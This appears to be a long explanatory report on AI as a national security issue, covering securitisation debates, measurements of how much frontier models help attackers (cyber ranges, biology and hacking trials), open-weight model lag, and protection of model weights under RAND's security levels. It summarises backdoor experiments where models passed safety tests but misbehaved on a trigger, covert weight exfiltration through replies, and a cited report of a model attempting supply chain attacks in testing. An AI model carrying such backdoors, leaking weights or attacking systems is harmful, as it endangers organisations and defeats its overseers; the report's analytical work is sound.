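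Technical organisations tended to speak of a danger to humanity. The study's clearest example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three years later, the center founded an institute to serve American defence and intelligence officials.

Governments' actions are better evidence than their statements. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, starts from the observation that all three use similar language about AI threats but their institutions respond differently. Four British and American measures fit the theory to different degrees.

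| Measure | Danger invoked | Ordinary rules set aside | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British renaming, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | None | Weak |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advanced models as a security concern | A classified threshold decides which models the government previews, but previews are voluntary | Partial |
| "Supply chain risk" label for Anthropic, 2026 | A supplier as a risk to defence | The government penalised a company during a dispute over military uses; the company could still sue, and did | Partial |
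| Export directive, June 2026 | Technology "essential to the national security" | A single letter removed two models from use | Strong, for 18 days |

RUSI regards the order and the directive as the clearest signs so far of securitisation. It accepts that governments may need to see models early, but contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act. The Act lets officials demand access using published legal powers, while nobody outside the American government can see its criteria.

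The 1998 version of the theory, with its declared emergency and suspended rules, describes little beyond those 18 days. Later scholars added a slower process, in which officials come to treat an issue as a threat through routine practice, without a dramatic announcement. The classified threshold and the habit of asking permission fit this version better. Leicht gives a similar account, in which officials often partly reverse their measures but something usually remains.

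### What critics and defenders say

Khlaaf and West complain mainly about risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped establish such thresholds for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday living. Industrial standards now include comparable figures. A protective system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times operators need it.

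By contrast, AI companies' frameworks contain aims such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure. Khlaaf and West blame this partly on talk of an arms race with China, which makes speed seem more important than proof. They also object that AI companies now both measure a risk and judge whether to accept it, whereas Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure it and let the public's representatives judge. As an example of the resulting attitude, they cite Vice President J.D. Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants. They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

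Khlaaf and West's numerical standard suits accidents better than attacks. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods, so last year's failure rate may be a poor guide to next year's. This does not weaken their point about who should set the limit. The change of name cannot have caused the vague thresholds, since Khlaaf and West trace these to "AI safety" organisations as well as to the companies. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, even gave the renamed institute a qualified welcome. She hoped it would investigate the weaknesses of models in military use, and warned against "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security.

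The other main criticism is that everyday harms are overlooked. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, objected when the British institute dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to bias scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

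Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that its focus had been on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Kyle referred bias to programmes including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. Narayan later listed further protections outside the institute, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without consent. The government therefore still addresses everyday harms, but the Fairness Innovation Challenge does not inspect systems already in use, and the ban does not help a family that has wrongly lost its benefits.

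Defenders say the national security approach has won attention and resources. Narayan has a seat in cabinet, and he said that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It is hard to credit the word "security" for this, because Britain announced its first funding before the institute had either name, and Narayan called the "safety of the British public" his non-negotiable priority. The evidence from America is stronger, because CAISI survived a hostile change of administration with a larger national security role. Leicht describes its return to influence as a recovery from "what seemed like a deathbed". CAISI's budget remained small, so the new approach seems to have expanded its role more than its funding.

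Leicht's own views moved between his two essays. In March 2025 he thought securitisation avoidable and gave five reasons to resist it:

- it removes decisions from expert and democratic scrutiny;
- it is hard to reverse;
- it makes access to AI less equal and conflict more likely;
- it could damage the competitive American industry;
- it could worsen safety by turning commercial competition into a military race.

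By August 2026 he considered the security risks real and some form of government control inevitable. He still worried about concentrated power and turned to ways of dividing it: a continuing role for civilian agencies, early legislation from Congress, protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluators good enough to compete with the NSA. He also wants an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a crash but cannot regulate airlines.

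## Misuse: how much a model adds to an attacker's ability

The national security case for controlling frontier AI depends partly on how much the models help attackers. A chatbot that correctly explains a dangerous technique adds nothing if the attacker could have read the same explanation in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is an attacker's chance of success with the model minus their chance with the best alternative.

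### Calculating uplift

In an invented example, a thousand novices each attempt an attack. With search engines and textbooks, 0.1 per cent of them succeed, which is one success. A model raises the rate to 0.3 per cent, so two more succeed. A single expert team has a 60 per cent chance of success without the model and a 70 per cent chance with it. The team's uplift is 10 percentage points, fifty times the novices' 0.2, but it adds a tenth of a success on average because there is only one team.

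| Attackers | Expected successes without the model | Expected successes with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 | 1,000 × 0.3% = 3 | 2 |
| One expert team | 1 × 60% = 0.6 | 1 × 70% = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 novices, plus 500 who try only because of the model | 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 | 1,500 × 0.3% = 4.5 | 3.5 |

The 500 extra novices matter because a model can change how many people attempt an attack as well as how often they succeed. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into computers.

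Counting successes treats all attacks as equally harmful. If an attack by the expert team would do 20 times as much damage as one by a novice, the team's extra 0.1 expected successes would add as much expected damage as the novices' extra two. Specialists can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about which attackers to worry about.

How much a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A hacker in late 2026 can already use free open-weight models as well as search engines. A new model may add a great deal compared with a search engine but little compared with last year's open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model has reason to prefer the second comparison, since withholding the new model would not remove the older one. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless while attackers' total ability keeps rising,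 and a government preparing for attacks needs to know that total.

Small changes in how often rare events happen are also very hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 7,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the novices' rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Researchers can't realistically run such a trial, so they measure easier things and draw conclusions from those.

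### Question sets and hacking puzzles

Asking a model questions with known answers is the cheapest kind of test, and evaluators can repeat it on every new model. In biology and chemistry, the UK AI Security Institute found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. A high score can show that a model has the relevant knowledge. A low score is some reassurance, although better prompting might raise it.

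A high score is weaker evidence of what a novice could do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical language. An expert may notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a novice may not realise it is wrong. The questions also don't test manual skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination.

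The equivalent in hacking is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. This is closer to misuse than answering questions is, because the model carries out the hack itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate for Anthropic's model on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says the puzzles are too simple and unrealistic, and seldom include the monitoring that defenders use.

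AISI also uses its puzzles to measure the rate of progress. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

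By that point the measure was close to its limit. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The human times were often estimates, since AISI had timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks. Still, METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the fast pace doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks.

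### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise play the attacker. They can follow up a promising answer and try approaches that no fixed test contains, so red-teaming is good at finding the worst a model can do. The results depend heavily on who takes part and how hard they try, and often no comparison group works without the model.

RAND's biological study of January 2024, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, had participants play non-state attackers planning a biological attack. A control group had only the internet, while the others also had one of two language models. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, meaning that any difference could easily have been due to chance. Every current frontier model is far more capable than the two tested. The study also covered only planning. Hong and colleagues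 place it among studies that tested people on text and information, and few of the public studies they found had gone on to laboratory work.

Experts can test a model's hacking ability on real products, so they have less need to guess whether a plan would work. The testing firm Irregular gives models goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 15 per cent for Sol.

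The consultancy Booz Allen got a much less alarming result when it tested nine frontier models on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. All nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But one flaw is a very small sample, and the models might succeed on others. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a frontier model found a real weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, for less than £150 in usage charges. It required five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

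### Simulated networks

A real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines, so a model that solves each puzzle separately might still fail partway through. AISI built simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, to test whether models can complete a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

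In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name.

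Both networks were easy targets. The model started with access to each network, and AISI had left a route for it to find. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations.

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, removes one of those advantages. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers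 to the fastest run, which cost $50. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

There are still reasons for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network had automated defences but no security team to respond, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

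Tests on a cyber range measure a model's ability, not its uplift (how much it adds to an attacker's ability), because nobody attempts the attack without the model for comparison. But a complete novice has almost no chance of finishing a task unaided if it takes an expert 20 hours, so the model's own success rate on that task is close to the uplift. This assumes the novice can get the model without its safeguards. An expert might have succeeded anyway, so the model would mostly save them time and money.

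### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause. But recruiting people, running the trial and analysing the results takes months, and by then developers have released better models.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Both groups received no instruction beyond safety training and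 a four-hour course on using AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main result concerned three of the five tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles, which together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, however, the true success rate with models could be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

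The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, far higher than the rates they saw. At those lower rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

Some of the other results point to a moderate effect. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this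 analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Participants' opinions help explain why the models did not do more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't. The models also made frequent mistakes about DNA assembly. Newer models may have fixed these mistakes, but a beginner would still have to learn the manual skills. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the work began, which would have made it hard to choose a flattering result afterwards.

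RAND ran a similar trial in hacking for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. It gave 157 people three complete attacks to attempt in a test setting, and half of the participants had AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. The models' safeguards hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three more tries.

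RAND published this on 28 May 2026, and within a month the same researchers had superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, and tested it with two publicly available models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program stalled.

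The second study had no control group, but it used the same challenges as the first, so the first study's participants who worked without AI provide a rough comparison. They almost always failed the harder challenges, so a novice who can install Claude Code has gone from almost no chance of solving them to a very good one. The newer models were better, and they did the work themselves, whereas the first study's chatbot users had to understand the advice and carry it out.

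It is less clear whether beginners or experts gain more. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the experienced teams gained a lot and the weaker ones did worse. The company did not assign the teams at random, so those that chose to use agents may have differed in other ways. Still, an agent in early 2026 plausibly needed a skilled person to direct it. RAND's later result suggests that this need is disappearing for routine attacks, which would help beginners most.

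### What Mythos Preview could do

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities when it announced the model and limited access to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a way for an attacker to use the flaw. Most attacks need both skills, and the announcement had put them together.

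The evidence on exploits strongly supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who saw little difference between the two models were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, often on tests that both had nearly completed.

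New tests that models had not yet maxed out, such as ExploitBench, showed the gap more clearly. But by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in the year, the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and more searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that its main advantage at finding flaws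 was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Models' improvement at writing exploits may matter more to attackers than any improvement at finding flaws. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, so attackers already have plenty of published flaws to choose from. Until recently, unskilled attackers needed a more skilled programmer to write the code to exploit even a known flaw, but Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent can now write it on demand. A model could therefore add a lot to an attacker's ability even if it is no better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

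### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview, but no developer can do this with an open-weight model, and users can often undo such a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, didn't even need this treatment in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. It refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use an ability without safeguards. (A thief who stole a closed model's weights would shorten it.)

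AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind frontier closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. AISI matched two leading open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
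| GLM-5.2 | Hacking puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test, which is the right choice for judging danger because an attacker can download whichever is best. An attacker may still accept a lower success rate from the weaker DeepSeek model because it is much cheaper. At advertised rates, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek.

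A joint British and American test in July suggests that the lag also depends on whether it is measured by first success or by reliability. CAISI (2026) and AISI examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights that month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so, but it was still well short of Mythos Preview's reliability. On average, it reached only step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. It also never gained full control over what a program runs, the most serious result on ExploitBench, which the best models achieved on about 20 of 41 flaws.

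Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the average gap in general ability had grown slightly from their October 2025 estimate of three months. The narrowing that AISI saw in hacking may not apply to other abilities.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its comparison whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two Astra models have since made another jump.

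### Do the tests understate or overstate the risk?

People who think the tests understate the risk point first to how evaluators use the models. In its puzzle tests, AISI deliberately sets a low limit on computing per task so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the time measure stops working. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still improving at 40 times that limit. A determined attacker could spend more on computing and build better software around the model. According to Thesis9, AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

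Weak prompting might have hidden some uplift in the biology trial. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could analyse pictures. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against the idea that participants simply used the models too little. But better use, after more than four hours of training, might still have helped. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because specialised biology tools have appeared since.

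The age of the models is a stronger reason for concern. The results of RAND's hacking trial went from reassuring to alarming when the model and tool changed. The same could happen in biology, but hacking is a poor guide to how quickly, because an AI agent can run a hacking program itself, while a person still has to do the laboratory work by hand.

Some people think the tests overstate the risk because they leave out obstacles a real attacker would face. The biology participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project, so even a large uplift in such a trial would not mean an equal uplift in completed attacks. In hacking, Zero Energy has removed the objection that models only find routes left for them, but no security team has yet tried to stop a model during an AISI test. Evaluators also switch off safeguards that the models'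 makers apply in public use.

Safeguards reduce what most customers can do with a closed model. The lack of a security team in the tests is also a gap in the evidence, but it matters less for organisations that don't have one. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. A small firm with overdue security updates and nobody watching its network closely resembles The Last Ones. So far, the evidence of high uplift is strongest for attacks on firms like this. The break-ins during Anthropic's own tests support this conclusion, since none of the three organisations noticed them.

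Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, or to watch for intruders. A test with only an attacker leaves this out, and Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations in which active defenders can detect and counter the attack. These evaluations would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. They would measure whether a model can break into a network before a defender using a similar model stops it, rather than simply whether it can break in.

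## Model protection: how hard a model should be to steal or sabotage

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a saboteur can make the model misbehave for its legitimate users. How much a developer should spend on preventing theft and sabotage depends on who is likely to attempt them and how long the model will stay ahead of what rivals can build themselves.

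### Four kinds of attack

An attacker can copy a model's weights, imitate the model through distillation, sabotage its training, or steal the research behind it. A defence against one of these may be useless against another.

Copying the weights gives a thief the whole model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of the field's security levels, notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, which helps the defender. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second, but would need 231 days if the hardware let out no more than 100 kilobytes per second. Customers might still get their answers under such a limit, because text takes up very little space, but RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether these limits work and how much they would disrupt normal use. A thief might also hide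 fragments of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking replies for this, to slow covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

A rival can distil a model without breaking in, by posing as a customer and training its own model on the answers it buys. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this. Developers can limit how many requests each account makes and watch for suspicious patterns, and RAND recommends both from SL3 upwards. A rival can get round the limit by opening several accounts, so it also matters whether developers check who their customers are. The distilled model is usually an imitation with gaps, since it learns only from the answers it was trained on.

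A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes one experiment in which 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output, and another in which models passed every safety test but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. Most defences work by detecting changes. Anthropic (2026) has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This check could expose weights that someone had altered after training, but not weights that corrupted data had spoiled from the start. Anthropic also now signs all its internal model traffic, and the signatures have so far caught one harmless fault.

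Research secrets are the hardest to contain. A new training method may fit on a page, and an engineer can memorize it. Many more people need to know these secrets than need to handle the weights, which is partly why RAND limited its study to weights. According to Delaney and Acharya, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Defences that help most | Defences that help little |
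|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The full model | Limits on outgoing data, few people with access, guarded hardware | Limits on customers' requests |
| Distillation | An imitation | Limits on requests, checks on customers | Encryption, isolated storage |
| Sabotage of training | A damaged or secretly altered model | Records of every change, checks on data, signed outputs | Limits on outgoing data |
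| Theft of research secrets | A quicker route to a similar model | Separating projects, vetting and monitoring staff | Limits on outgoing data |

The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* sets different physical requirements for sites that guard only weights and encryption keys than for sites that must also resist sabotage and the theft of algorithms. The task force is a cross-industry group that is writing a standard for SL5.

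### RAND's attackers and their routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked for frontier AI companies and six who worked in national security for governments. It grouped attackers by their resources, listed the ways they could reach a model's weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and then worked out the defences.

The five classes of attacker run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so the same intelligence agency could mount a modest operation against one company and a huge one against another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies RAND's classes to cybercrime, describes an OC1 operation as having several days and up to $1,000. An OC3 operation has the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up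 to $1 million. An OC5 operation can use the equivalent of 1,000 specialists for years and spend up to $1 billion.

These budgets can mislead because, as RAND warns, a state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it for very little. AI may also have made the lowest budget out of date, since RAND's later tests of a hacking agent suggest that $1,000 now buys an amateur more than it did in 2024.

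RAND found 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access controls, and bypassing the main defences. The other five are physical entry, access to isolated networks or data, attacks through suppliers, the recruitment or coercion of people, and attacks specific to AI. RAND had evidence that attackers had used most of these methods.

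The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation using that route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore those eight routes, but it would then be vulnerable to attack by a state.

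The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical entry and what states can do, subjects on which most of the evidence is secret. RAND's lower security levels therefore have firmer support than its upper ones.

### The five security levels

Each defence blocks a route of attack, and RAND assigned most defences to the lowest level at which an attacker could feasibly use that route. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

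| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Several days, up to $1,000 | Regular updates, multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
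| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | State resources; top nations can run over 100 such operations a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
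| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but one can only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system can. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

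A system's security level depends on its weakest part. If a developer guards its main servers at SL4 but a researcher has left a copy of the weights on an ordinary machine, a thief only needs to get past that machine's security.

A hypothetical developer that meets SL2 in full illustrates what a missing level means in practice. It stores the weights in a guarded data centre, encrypts them in transit, and gives its 60 authorised engineers physical security keys. A lone hacker spends three weeks sending the engineers fake login pages. One engineer enters a password, but the hacker can't log in without the physical key and moves on to an easier target.

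A crime syndicate then bribes one of the 60. This engineer has a key, a password and a good reason to be on the server, so the system decrypts the weights as usual. The system logs the copying, and someone may notice it later, but by then the syndicate has the model. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's definition and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, the same engineer could use the model only through software that runs it without releasing its weights. A colleague would have to approve sensitive access, and automatic monitoring would look for unusual behaviour in real time. The syndicate could still try bribing two people, but it would also have to defeat a second, independent layer of defence. A state agency might defeat the software by exploiting an unknown flaw, which is why RAND no longer relies on software alone at SL4.

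### What a theft is worth in months

A rival that steals a model saves the time of building an equal one. Delaney and Acharya argue that a rival that wants to lead rather than follow must steal new models while their developers are still testing them privately.

In the table, a developer keeps a new model in-house for four months before releasing it, and a rival working alone would match it either four or eight months after release. Four months is Edwards and Emberson's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in general ability. Eight months is within the seven-to-ten-month lead that experts give the United States over China, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*.

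| When the rival steals the model | Months gained if it trails by four months | Months gained if it trails by eight months |
|---|---|---|
| As training ends | 8 | 12 |
| On the day of release | 4 | 8 |
| Three months after release | 1 | 5 |
| Eight months after release | 0 | 0 |

The thief would lose some of this time setting up the model and finding enough chips to run it. But a stolen model that can do AI research would also help the thief build the next one, so the gain could grow. The measured lags may also be too short, because any undetected distillation or theft would already have shortened them.

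Protection therefore matters most between the start of training and release, and a defence can be useful even if it does not last forever. If a thief broke in as training ended, the hardware limit that made copying take 231 days would cut the 12-month gain to a little over four months and the eight-month gain to almost nothing.

This calculation applies to a state that is competing to lead. A terrorist group has no programme of its own that could catch up, so a stolen model's value to it depends on how soon an open-weight model offers the same help. The need to prevent sabotage does not depend on the lag.

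### Where developers stand

Delaney and Acharya acknowledge that outsiders can't say exactly which security level any company has reached. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the rest comes from accidents they have had.

Google said in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model had "been aligned with RAND SL2", a level meant to stop one capable person with $10,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a similar phrase, "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", as vague. It gave half marks for measurable security targets because RAND doesn't attach a probability to the word "likely". In an essay, the think tank IFP complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific security measures for models of comparable danger. People who worked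 on RAND's security levels wrote the essay, so it isn't an independent check on them.

Anthropic has published more detail, including on where it has lowered its aims. In May 2025 it adopted a stricter standard, ASL-3, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes as partly a defence against weight theft. The same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control from the threats the standard had to withstand, according to its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 was weaker than SL3 on insiders. The planned controls were still substantial, including approval by several people for access to weights and fake weights to trap intruders.

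Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its old policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but says Anthropic can't commit to this alone, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Anthropic itself aims to be well protected against "most attackers". One of the developers most worried about theft has therefore made its strictest standard depend on its competitors.

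Several known security failures required no state attacker. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably a second. In January 2025, researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That July, an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. These cases are weak evidence of how the companies would fare against a determined spy agency, but they suggest that at least some of them had not mastered basic security.

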